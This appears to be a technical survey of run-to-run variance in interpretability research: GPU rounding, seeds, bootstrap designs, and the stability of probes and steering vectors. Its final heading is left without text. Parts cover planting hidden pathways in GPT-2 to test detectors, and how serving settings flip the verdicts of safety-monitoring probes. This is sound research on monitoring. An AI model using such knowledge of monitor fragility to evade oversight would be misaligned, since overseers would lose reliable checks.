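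Cooper and colleagues ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with identical software at temperature 0. In bfloat16, the models produced text that differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

Whether a token changes depends on the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is 0.05 and a change of GPU reduces it by 0.06, the second token overtakes the first. Median gaps were between 4 and 19, but about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1. The median shift between GPUs was 0.063 in bfloat16. At the first token where two texts differed, the median gap was 0.125.

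Below a gap of 0.1, the share of tokens at risk was roughly proportional to the size of the shift. Ten times more precision therefore changes about a tenth as many tokens, but doesn't guarantee that none will change. LayerCast reduced the median shift to a few hundred-thousandths, and at most 0.51% of problems still differed.

If each token has a probability p of changing, the probability that a text of L tokens differs somewhere is

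P(different text) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The bfloat16 figures imply a p of a few in a thousand. With p = 0.002, the probability is 0.2% for one token, 18% for 100 tokens and 86% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues compared such predictions with the measured rates. The typical prediction was about 1.5 times the measured rate, which is close given that the rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

Activation patching usually measures logits at a single position, so a different GPU shifts the score slightly without changing any text. A shift of 0.063 would be about 2% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the name task. The shift would be much smaller in float32.

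Cooper and colleagues also wrote matrix multiplication kernels, called ReproFuse, that avoid tensor cores and fix the order of addition for each input shape. The kernels' outputs were bitwise identical on all three GPUs. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the generated text still differed on one problem, where two tokens were exactly tied on the H100. The attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace, caused the difference.

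A model's outputs can differ between runs without changing a study's conclusions. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a model ran on two GPUs of the same architecture with the same batch-invariant server. About 58% of its outputs in the main experiments differed, so batch invariance does not extend across GPUs. Yet accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine recomputed main results led to the same verdict.

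### A causal intervention study on a second GPU

An interpretability result can change much more than this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied interventions that replace an activation and make the model give the intended answer. Such an intervention can succeed through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. To detect when this happened, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the benchmark prompts, but some interventions activated them.

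Liu and Chen then tested how well several detectors could pick out the successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway. They graded the detectors by AUROC (called AUC earlier), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code, settings and seed on a different GPU. Some of the results were:

| Result | Original GPU | NVIDIA H20 |
|---|---|---|
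| Detector based on the unusual part of the replaced activation | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Detector based on holding later neurons to their normal range | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Detector based on distance from typical activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Successes that depended on a planted pathway | 246 of 1,024 | 66 of 853 |

The first detector fell by 0.21, from moderately useful to no better than guessing. The small number of successes does not explain the drop, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.04 if the interventions were independent.

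Liu and Chen attribute the changes to matrix decompositions and optimisation. Their code uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by strength. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, and when two directions are almost equally strong, a tiny rounding difference can rotate them. The planted pathways use directions from subspaces of this kind, so the same seed may have planted different pathways on the two GPUs.

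Some interventions also rely on distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's answer. DAS took 150 steps in the standard version and 300 in a restricted one, so early rounding differences could grow during training. The run on the second GPU therefore tested partly different interventions, much as a run with a new seed would have. To isolate the effect of rounding on the detectors, a researcher could save the decompositions and trained directions from the first GPU and load them on the second.

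Because of this result, Liu and Chen report scores only as averages over configurations. This works better for the larger models, whose averages cover up to 24 configurations, than for GPT-2, whose averages cover at most five. The average of five independent results would still have a standard error of about 45% of their standard deviation, and these configurations are not fully independent because they share prompts.

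### What to record

A difference in results can be impossible to explain afterwards if settings are missing. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) compared language models under different settings, including GPU type. In three of its older experiments, batch size had also varied between 1 and 32, so the paper could not attribute the differences to the setting under study.

| Item | What to write down |
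|---|---|
| GPU | Model, number of GPUs, and how they share the network |
| Library versions | PyTorch, CUDA, the driver, the serving or interpretability library, and the attention backend |
| Precision | Format of the weights, the computation and the stored activations, and whether TF32 was on |
| Batch size | The size, the order of the prompts, and what happened to an incomplete last batch |
| Padding | Side, length and attention mask |

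Padding consists of dummy tokens added to shorter prompts to match the length of the longest one in the batch. A mask should hide these tokens from the model, but Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* that programming errors can leave them unmasked. When they deliberately let padding influence Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, even small amounts shifted the activations. Higher precision would not fix a masking error. Even correctly masked padding can alter the rounding, because it changes the shape of the input.

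Saving the exact input tokens is also worthwhile. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that experiments running past midnight had used different prompts. The date change alone made up to 37.6% of outputs differ between GPUs, which looked just like a hardware effect until they fixed the date.

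## How to design repeated runs

A researcher who records all of these settings and fixes the seed can usually get the same number again. It is tempting to treat this as a reason to believe the number. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A seed fixes every random draw the program requests, and deterministic algorithms fix the arithmetic.
2. Anyone who runs the same code in the same environment therefore gets the same number.
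3. A number that comes out the same every time does not depend on chance.
4. Researchers can therefore trust the number.

Steps 1 and 2 are right, provided that every generator has a seed and the batches, precision and GPU stay the same. Step 3 is wrong because a fixed seed reproduces only one draw from the distribution of results across seeds. Repeating the run with that seed doesn't show how wide the distribution is, just as rereading the record of one die roll doesn't show what other rolls would give.

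Using a single fixed seed is still common. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 24 did so. Bethard quotes one paper that fixed an arbitrary seed "to ensure reproducibility", and objects that a fixed seed often fails to reproduce results on GPUs and that an arbitrary seed may make a model look worse than it could be. Deterministic algorithms largely solve the first problem, but the result still comes from only one seed.

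Being able to regenerate a number is still valuable, mainly for finding bugs. Before measuring variation for *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues ran their training code five times with each of five seeds for every source of randomness. They also interrupted runs after every pass through the data and resumed them. These tests exposed many bugs. One of their five tasks, image segmentation, never became perfectly repeatable, so they trained that model 200 times with all seeds fixed to measure the remaining noise.

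Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to give every source of variation a different, recorded seed in each run. The results vary as much as they would if no seed were fixed, and a researcher can regenerate a strange run to find out what went wrong. Never fixing a seed prevents researchers from settling on a favourite, and Bouthillier and colleagues call it the simplest way to randomise an experiment, but not the best. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, regard the seed as part of the algorithm and also want researchers to report it with the results.

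### Four kinds of repetition

What a repeated run tests depends on what the researcher changes.

| What changes between runs | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Nothing (an exact repeat) | A bug or nondeterministic computation |
| The method's seeds | Randomness in the method, such as a probe's initial weights |
| The data, through bootstrap resampling | Dependence on the particular prompts or examples |
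| A setting, such as the corruption method or metric | Dependence on the analyst's choices |

The bootstrap simulates collecting new data. The researcher draws 500 prompts with replacement from an original set of 500, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% not at all. The researcher then has to repeat every step of the analysis that used the data on the new set. Méloux and colleagues, for example, reran their whole circuit-finding procedure on each of 100 resamples. Recomputing only the final score of a circuit found on the original prompts would not show how much the circuit itself varies.

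With a trained probe, resampling could put copies of the same example in both the training and the test data. Bouthillier and colleagues avoid this by training on the resample and testing on the examples it left out. They prefer this to cross-validation, which they think underestimates the variance because its repetitions are correlated.

If all 500 prompts come from the same 15 templates, as in the experiments on GPT-2 small's name task, so does every bootstrap resample. The bootstrap therefore gives little information about how the result would change with a new template. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts would better reflect that uncertainty, though 15 templates are not many to resample.

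Settings that the researcher changes need separate treatment because they aren't drawn at random. An average over three metrics depends on which three the researcher chose, and the standard deviation across them has no obvious meaning. Méloux and colleagues therefore separate variance, which they measure by resampling, from robustness to the analyst's choices. To assess robustness, it is usually clearer to report the result under each setting than to average the results.

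### Where to spend ten runs

Suppose that the choice of dataset contributes a variance of 0.010 to a score and the choice of seed contributes 0.004. These shares are called variance components. If the two effects simply add up, the variance of an average is

data component / number of datasets + seed component / number of seeds

With ten runs, the researcher could choose among these designs:

| Design | From data | From seeds | Variance of the average | Its square root |
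|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, ten seeds | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 | 0.102 |
| Ten datasets, one shared seed | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| Ten datasets, each with its own seed | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.037 |

For the same number of runs, changing both the dataset and the seed each time gives an average almost three times as precise as changing only the seed. With one dataset, the variance would stay at or above 0.010 even with a thousand seeds.

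Using one dataset also hides the problem, because the ten scores would vary only with the seed. The usual calculation would put the uncertainty of their average at √(0.004/10), or 0.02. The real figure is 0.102, about five times as large, and 0.02 is correct only for a claim about that one dataset.

Bouthillier and colleagues give a more general formula. If V is the variance of a single run, k the number of runs and ρ the average correlation between runs, then

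variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

Ten runs on one dataset share the data component, so ρ is 0.010/0.014, or 0.71, and the formula again gives 0.0104. Adding runs shrinks only the first term. To reduce the second, the researcher has to vary more of what the runs share.

A researcher can estimate the seed and data components with a small pilot, for example five datasets with three seeds each. The variance among the three scores on a dataset, averaged over the five datasets, estimates the seed component. The variance among the five dataset averages estimates the data component plus a third of the seed component, so subtracting that third gives an estimate of the data component. Five datasets give only a rough estimate, but it is usually enough to show which component dominates.

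In ordinary machine learning, the largest source of variation between runs is often the choice of data. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time in image, text and protein-binding tasks, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variation, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Raste and colleagues also found that random data splits affected results more than randomness in training did, for neural networks and two tree-based methods.

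Bouthillier and colleagues compared an ideal design, which repeats everything including the search for good training settings, with faster designs that don't repeat the search. When they varied only the initial weights, up to 100 runs were at best as informative as two ideal runs. When they varied everything except the search, 100 runs were as informative as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs took 21 hours without repeating the search and 1,070 hours with the ideal design.

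These experiments measured how well models predict. The balance between sources of variation may be different for an interpretability metric, which is a reason to run the pilot. For example, an SAE trained on billions of tokens may depend more on its initial weights than on the exact sample of text.

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, extends the same reasoning to several sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate the appropriateness of language learners' responses. The paper first estimates how much of the variation comes from prompts, models and their combinations, then predicts how dependable an average would be with other numbers of prompts, models and runs.

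The error variance for a ranking, like ICC(3,1), excludes differences in strictness between prompts and includes only changes in the order of the responses. Suppose that reordering by prompts contributes a variance of 0.020 and variation between runs contributes 0.010. Ten runs with one prompt then give an error variance of 0.021, while two runs with each of five prompts give 0.005 for the same number of ratings.

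The researcher also has to decide whether to treat the judge model as a random factor or a fixed one. Differences between judge models count as error if the judge stands for any capable model, but not if the claim concerns one named model.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on whether the researcher wants to know the average, the spread or the chance of a rare outcome. For independent runs with normally distributed errors, the 95% intervals are:

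| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | True average: estimate plus or minus this many estimated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.37 |

If three runs give a standard deviation of 0.01, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.06. Three runs can be enough to show that a metric is very unstable, but three similar results are weak evidence that it is stable. Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for quoting a standard deviation, though the true value may still be nearly twice the estimate.

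The output of an exact repeat either matches or doesn't. If a run differs with probability p, all n runs match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so 100 matching runs are compatible with a difference rate of up to about 3%. This approximation is too crude for small n. After five matching runs, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

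Detecting rare outcomes takes many runs. One continuation appeared in 8 of Thinking Machines' 1,000 completions. Five runs would have had only a 4% chance of producing it, and a researcher would need about 370 runs for a 95% chance.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from their average. The standard error describes how far the average of n independent runs typically lies from the true average, and equals the standard deviation divided by √n. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is about 0.03. More runs will reduce the standard error, while the standard deviation will settle near its true value.

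A reader who plans to run the method once needs the standard deviation, and one who wants to know whether the average differs from chance needs the standard error. Papers print both as "±", and with ten runs, confusing them can cause an error of a factor of about three. Under the conference checklist reproduced in van der Ben and colleagues' paper, authors should state which of the two they show, how they calculated it and which sources of variation it covers. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, if a probe has an average accuracy of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a two-standard-deviation bar reaches 1.02. Plotting the individual runs is better in such cases.

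### Comparing two methods on shared seeds

Using the same random draws for two methods can cancel out some of the randomness when comparing them. Suppose both methods score higher on easy prompts. If each method gets its own random prompts, one may score higher only because its prompts were easier. Giving both the same prompts removes this source of difference. Sharing a seed does not guarantee the same draws, so it is safest to save the prompts, data splits and noise and reuse them for both methods.

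For methods A and B with n runs each, the variance of the average difference is

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × ρ × SD of A × SD of B) / n

where SD is the standard deviation and ρ is now the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. With separate seeds, ρ is zero. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.10 and there are ten seeds, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 with separate seeds. It is 0.014 with shared seeds and a correlation of 0.9. A difference of 0.05 would be unremarkable with separate seeds and convincing with shared ones.

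Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested paired seeds on a simulated economy in which a government learns a tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Each version ran on the same 22 seeds. In one experiment, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were independent, the interval widened to between −0.097 and 0.018, which includes zero.

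The correlations between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma suggests that a given seed leads the government to much the same kind of tax regime with or without the basic income. Two interpretability methods may have much less in common. Pairing leaves the variance unchanged if the correlation ρ is zero and increases it if ρ is negative.

Pairing runs when in doubt does little harm with ten or more seeds, but it can do harm with three. Bouthillier and colleagues advise it because they think it does no harm even where it cannot help much, as with the initial weights of two different architectures. But a paired analysis of three seeds has only three differences from which to estimate the error. If the scores are uncorrelated, its 95% interval is typically about 50% wider than that of an ordinary comparison of the same six runs. With ten seeds, it is about 8% wider.

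Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing methods A and B by the proportion of pairs of runs in which A beats B. They call A better if a bootstrap interval for this proportion lies above 0.5 and extends past 0.75. In their simulations, this test missed about 30% of real improvements and found a false one about 5% of the time. Comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and found a false one about 10% of the time. To detect a true proportion of 0.75 reliably, they recommend 29 runs of each method. By the same formula, a proportion of 0.6 would take 181 runs of each, so confirming small advantages often takes too many runs to be practical.

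### Choosing a seed after seeing the results

If a researcher tries ten seeds and reports the best, the result will be too high. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A probe that averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03 would appear to reach about 0.85. A reader who sees only "seed 42" can't tell whether it was the only seed tried or the best of ten.

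Bethard nevertheless recommends choosing the best seed, as researchers already do with the learning rate and other training settings. The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. Someone who needs one good probe to monitor a model can train ten with different seeds, pick the best on validation data and report its accuracy on fresh test data, which is a fair measure of that probe. But a claim about how well the model's activations reveal a concept, or how well a method works, concerns the whole distribution of results across seeds, which the best seed misrepresents.

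Bethard also considers it risky to compare two architectures by varying only the seed, as 24 of the 85 papers did. Because all other training settings stay fixed, the runs cover a narrow and possibly unfair sample of what each architecture can do. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise advise varying as much as possible. Bethard does consider it safe to use seeds to measure how sensitive one method is to chance.

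Researchers can avoid most selection problems by fixing the list of seeds and the number of runs in advance and reporting every run. Consecutive seeds, such as 0 to 9, make it obvious if one is missing. Any rule for excluding failed runs should also be set before the runs start. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant is another form of selection, even if the paper reports every seed.

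### A formula for agreement across seeds

Averages and standard deviations suit single numbers, but many interpretability methods return a set, such as the heads in a circuit. For these, Barez and colleagues propose a measure of agreement across K seeds:

Seed-Stability = (1 / (K(K − 1))) × the sum of Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set found with seed i, and Align is any measure of similarity between two sets, such as the Jaccard index. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the result is the average similarity between two different runs. If three circuits have pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.6.

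Three circuits that all overlap by 0.6 have the same average overlap as two identical circuits and a third that overlaps with each by 0.4, although in the second case the researcher should probably look for a fault in the third run. The overlap of each pair is therefore worth publishing. The pairs are also not independent. Ten seeds give 45 pairs from only ten runs, so dividing the standard deviation of the pairs by √45 would make the average look more certain than it is. The formula also does not correct for overlap by chance, which grows with the size of the sets.

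Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to report which findings recur under every seed and which appear under only some. To measure how much results vary across settings, they propose dividing the gap between the highest and lowest result by the average result. Scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 would give 0.25. This ratio becomes erratic when the average is close to zero, as patching effects often are. Testing more settings can also widen the gap but never narrow it, so a more thorough study may look less robust.

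### What interpretability papers report

Barez and colleagues write that reproducibility is "often underreported" in the field, and Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom give uncertainty estimates for circuits. Neither group supports its claim with a count of papers like Bethard's. Individual papers show how much practice varies.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used seed 42 for all their experiments. They report that reruns with other seeds gave "roughly the same" results, but they don't give the number of seeds or the scores. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. This is more informative and identifies the type of error bar, but a standard deviation from three runs is very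 imprecise.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates probing as reproducible, SAEs and attention-based explanations as not reproducible, and concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through human-named concepts, as a "maybe". These ratings apply to whole families of methods, so an individual probing study may still not be reproducible.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates interpretability research from its code and other working materials as well as its text. Its developers applied it to 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents, checking among other things whether the implementation supports the claims. Access to the code makes exact repeats possible, but a reviewer still has to change the seeds to learn how much a result varies. For Hou and colleagues' probes, an exact repeat could confirm the scores for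 seed 42, but the reviewer would need the scores for the other seeds to know how wide a range "roughly" covers.

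## Activation probes and steering vectors

Some AI companies use probes to monitor language models in public use. A company usually trains such a probe once, on activations computed at one batch size and precision, and then runs it under whatever settings its servers use. Different settings change the activations slightly, which could change the probe's classifications. Khatri measured how often the classifications change.

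### One probe under different settings

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, bfloat16 and float16. Each model processed film-review sentences and text messages, then generated 20 tokens at temperature 0. Khatri stored activations from four layers at the last token of the prompt and at generated tokens 5, 10 and 20. The probes classified reviews as positive or negative, and messages as spam or ordinary.

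Khatri trained every probe at batch size 4 in one precision and applied it unchanged to activations from the other settings. All runs used seed 42 and deterministic algorithms. Khatri excluded the probes affected by Gemma's undefined float16 values, which left 768 of the 864.

In 1,392 comparisons at the prompt, changing the settings changed a probe's accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points, and in 74% of them accuracy did not change at all. For probes trained in float32 on the last layer, Khatri also compared verdicts text by text between pairs of runs that differed in batch size, precision or both.

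| Position | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the model ran in float32 and only the batch size varied. They all come from the same 1,870 test texts, combined with different models, probes, positions and batch sizes, so they are not independent tests.

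### How rounding changes a verdict

Changing the batch size in bfloat16 shifts activations by roughly 1%. This usually doesn't change a probe's classification, because there are only two possible classes and most activations lie well to one side of the boundary between them. It changes a language model's output more often, because there are more than 100,000 possible tokens and the top two are often almost tied. At the prompt, the same change of batch size altered 0.14% of the probes' classifications and 2.1% of the models' first generated tokens.

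Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues from a different text in each. Changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by token 20 for 25% of texts in bfloat16, 3.6% in float16 and none in float32. A probe applied at token 20 may therefore receive the activation of a different word in a different sentence.

The size of the rounding error mainly affected how many texts diverged. Among texts that diverged, 12.5% to 15.8% of verdicts changed at token 20, whichever setting caused the divergence. For a new batch size in bfloat16, about 26% of texts diverged and 13.2% of their verdicts changed, which accounts for 3.4% of all verdicts, compared with a measured total of 3.6%.

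The difficulty of classifying the texts that diverged probably does not explain the changed verdicts. At the prompt, before any divergence, only 0.11% of verdicts on these same texts changed. The probes were also about as accurate on text that had diverged as on text that had not.

Whether a changed verdict is a mistake depends on the probe's purpose. A probe for the sentiment of a film review should give the same verdict whatever the model writes afterwards, but a monitor of the model's output should sometimes change its verdict when the output changes. Khatri suggests that companies with output monitors use batch-invariant generation, or pass the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. Passing the text through again makes the verdict on that text repeatable, but the server may still generate a different text next time.

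### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

Suppose a probe classifies the same 1,000 texts in two runs. In the second run, 16 predictions change from right to wrong and 12 change from wrong to right. Although 28 predictions change, accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points because most of the gains and losses cancel.

In Khatri's data, the share of changed verdicts was about twice the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times the change at token 20. The ratio grows because gains and losses can cancel only when several verdicts change. On average, fewer than one verdict per test set changed at the prompt, compared with about 26 at token 20. If each of those 26 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change would typically be about four texts, or 0.4 points, close to the measured 0.31.

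Per-example agreement counts every changed verdict, so it better measures whether a monitor would treat the same user the same way twice. Cohen's kappa, which corrects this agreement for chance, fell from 0.999 at the prompt to 0.941 at token 20. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points on average, so the probes still ranked the texts almost equally well. Verdicts changed towards each class about equally often (6,671 and 6,813 times at token 20), so the overall share of each verdict barely changed.

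### What retraining adds

An earlier study had a similar result for prompts, but it is not independent support because Khatri co-wrote it. *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (Khatri and Chan, 2026) reproduced safety probes across several model families and, according to Khatri, found that batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged.

Batches of 4 to 16 are small for a public server, however, and larger batches may use different kernels. Spam and film reviews are also fairly easy to classify. A probe for subtler harms would probably have more texts close to its boundary, so rounding could change more of its classifications.

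Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study cannot show whether 0.47 points is large compared with the effect of a new training seed. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) provides a rough comparison from image-generating models. It reports three fits of each probe, each with a new sample of training images and new training randomness. On CIFAR-10 images, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three fits had a median of 0.75 points and a maximum of 2.09. If probes on language models vary as much, retraining a probe would usually matter more than changing the batch size at the prompt.

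*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 seeds for each design. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, instead of the median seed, lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median gain of 0.003. Switching from a simple linear design to the best design lowered the test loss from 0.064 to 0.025. The paper describes this as more than 13 times the gain from seed selection, based on the median gain, but it is only about five times the average gain.

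Choosing a seed by validation loss may bring only a small gain even when seeds make a large difference, because validation loss can be a poor guide to which seed will do best on new data. The Gemini paper reports that the best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one, and that results for some designs varied widely.

Smaller studies often can't separate the effects of different sources of randomness. One experiment in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses three seeds, each of which sets both the data split and the probe's initial weights. The paper's main runs don't seed the initial weights.

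*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful setup, where every random step has its own generator. The setup also avoids Python's `hash()` function, which can give the same text a different number each time Python starts. A script that uses those numbers to assign examples to cross-validation folds can produce new folds in every run, even with a fixed seed. Rerunning the study's code reproduces every reported number except the scores from a language-model judge. However, the reproduced numbers all come from seed 42.

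### Similar accuracy, different directions

A linear probe's weights form a direction in activation space. Researchers often interpret this direction, compare it with others or use it to steer the model, so they need to know whether retraining the probe gives the same one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

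Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared directions in this way. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then fitted 150 probes to predict from an activation whether the patch would produce the right answer. They fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time.

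At the main layers studied, the probes' AUROC had a median standard deviation of only 0.011 across the five cross-validation folds. The weights were less stable. The median cosine similarity between the two least similar of a probe's five versions was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, an angle of more than 30 degrees. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate questions would probably have differed more.

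Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes for toxic text, each on a separate set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between two probes was 0.25. Random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0, so the probes were only weakly similar.

Probes can have similar accuracy and different weights because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise. Suppose an activation has only two values:

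first value = signal + noise

second value = noise

The best probe subtracts the second value from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The two classes differ only in the first value, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0), 45 degrees from the probe's direction. In a real model with thousands of values, many combinations can cancel the noise about equally well, and the training examples determine which one the probe learns.

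Mehrafarin and Konstas also computed the difference between the two class averages for each of the five fits. Even the least similar pair of these differences had a median cosine similarity of 0.99. A researcher who wants to know how two classes differ inside a model should therefore use the difference between averages, even if a trained probe classifies better.

A low cosine between two probes can also exaggerate their disagreement. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, where a difference in weights has almost no effect on the verdicts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

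weighted cosine = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) × (w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the same texts. In the paper's tests of probes on new kinds of statements, it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Wehner and Fritz's probes could therefore agree on most texts despite their cosine of 0.25.

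Analysts' choices can change the direction as much as new training data does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that three standard fitting methods produced three distinct directions that all separated the classes cleanly. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which features had the largest weights in a logistic regression depended heavily on the regularisation (the penalty for large weights), so the paper's main analysis uses a method without that setting.

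Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar effect when comparing two ways of summarising a prompt's activations. One took the maximum of each activation value over all tokens, and the other used only the last token. In four models, the resulting directions for harmful requests were about 73 degrees apart on average, but each still had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the other method's activations.

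### Testing whether a direction is stable

Bootstrapping the training data is one way to test whether a probe's direction is stable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains probes with 2,049 parameters on only 64 texts, so the directions could easily have been noise. The paper redraws the 32 pairs of texts with replacement 200 times, retrains the probe each time and measures the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original. An average above 0.8 counts as stable.

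That cut-off is less demanding than it seems, because every resample reuses the original texts. For a direction computed as a difference between averages, pure noise would give a cosine of about 0.71, and a cosine of 0.8 would correspond to only about 0.44 between directions from two separate samples of the same size. These figures may not hold exactly for trained probes, but they are a reason to compare separate samples instead when there is enough data.

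### Why a stable steering vector can still fail

Researchers often compute a steering vector as a difference between averages, so it should usually be more stable than a probe's weights, but its effects can still be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies this problem in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering towards many of these behaviours works on average, but on some prompts it has no effect or the opposite effect.

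One way to compute a steering vector is to subtract the activations for an answer without the target behaviour from those for an answer with it, then average these differences over many questions. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answers were well separated along the steering vector.

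Averaging can produce a stable vector even when the individual differences hardly agree. Suppose all differences have the same length and the average cosine between two of them is c. The cosine between a vector made from n questions and the vector from an unlimited number is then approximately

√(n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

The expression under the root is the same as the ICC of an average of n measurements when a single measurement has an ICC of c. For three values of c, the formula gives:

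| Average cosine between two differences (c) | One question | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the vector looks stable, since 100 questions are enough for a cosine of 0.92, but the difference for a typical single question is 77 degrees away from it. The vector describes the average well but is a poor guide to what would change the model's answer to any one question. Adding more questions makes the average more precise without bringing the individual differences closer together.

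The formula also suggests that vectors converge faster for behaviours that are easier to steer, because convergence speed and steerability both depend on how well the differences agree. Braun reports that a vector's convergence reflects how steerable the behaviour is. Speed of convergence may therefore be more informative than the final cosine, which is close to 1 in every row of the table.

Two steering vectors can also point in different directions and work about equally well. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompts, which produced distinct vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A low cosine similarity between two laboratories' vectors therefore does not by itself show that one of them is wrong.

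Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question and rotated the model's last prompt activation towards it, which raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used a single direction, averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. This shows that useful directions existed for most questions and that averaging removed what made them useful. The 85% is not a practical score, however, because building each question's direction required knowing the right answer.

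Steering can fail in a perfectly repeatable way. Suppose a vector shifts the model's answers by 0.5 in the desired direction on 70% of prompts and by 0.5 in the wrong direction on the other 30%, for an average shift of 0.2 in the desired direction. A second vector, trained on new questions and with a cosine similarity near 1 to the first, would probably give the same average and fail on mostly the same prompts. Researchers can detect the problem by reporting the effect on each prompt, or at least the share of prompts on which steering backfires.

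## Circuits found again on resampled data

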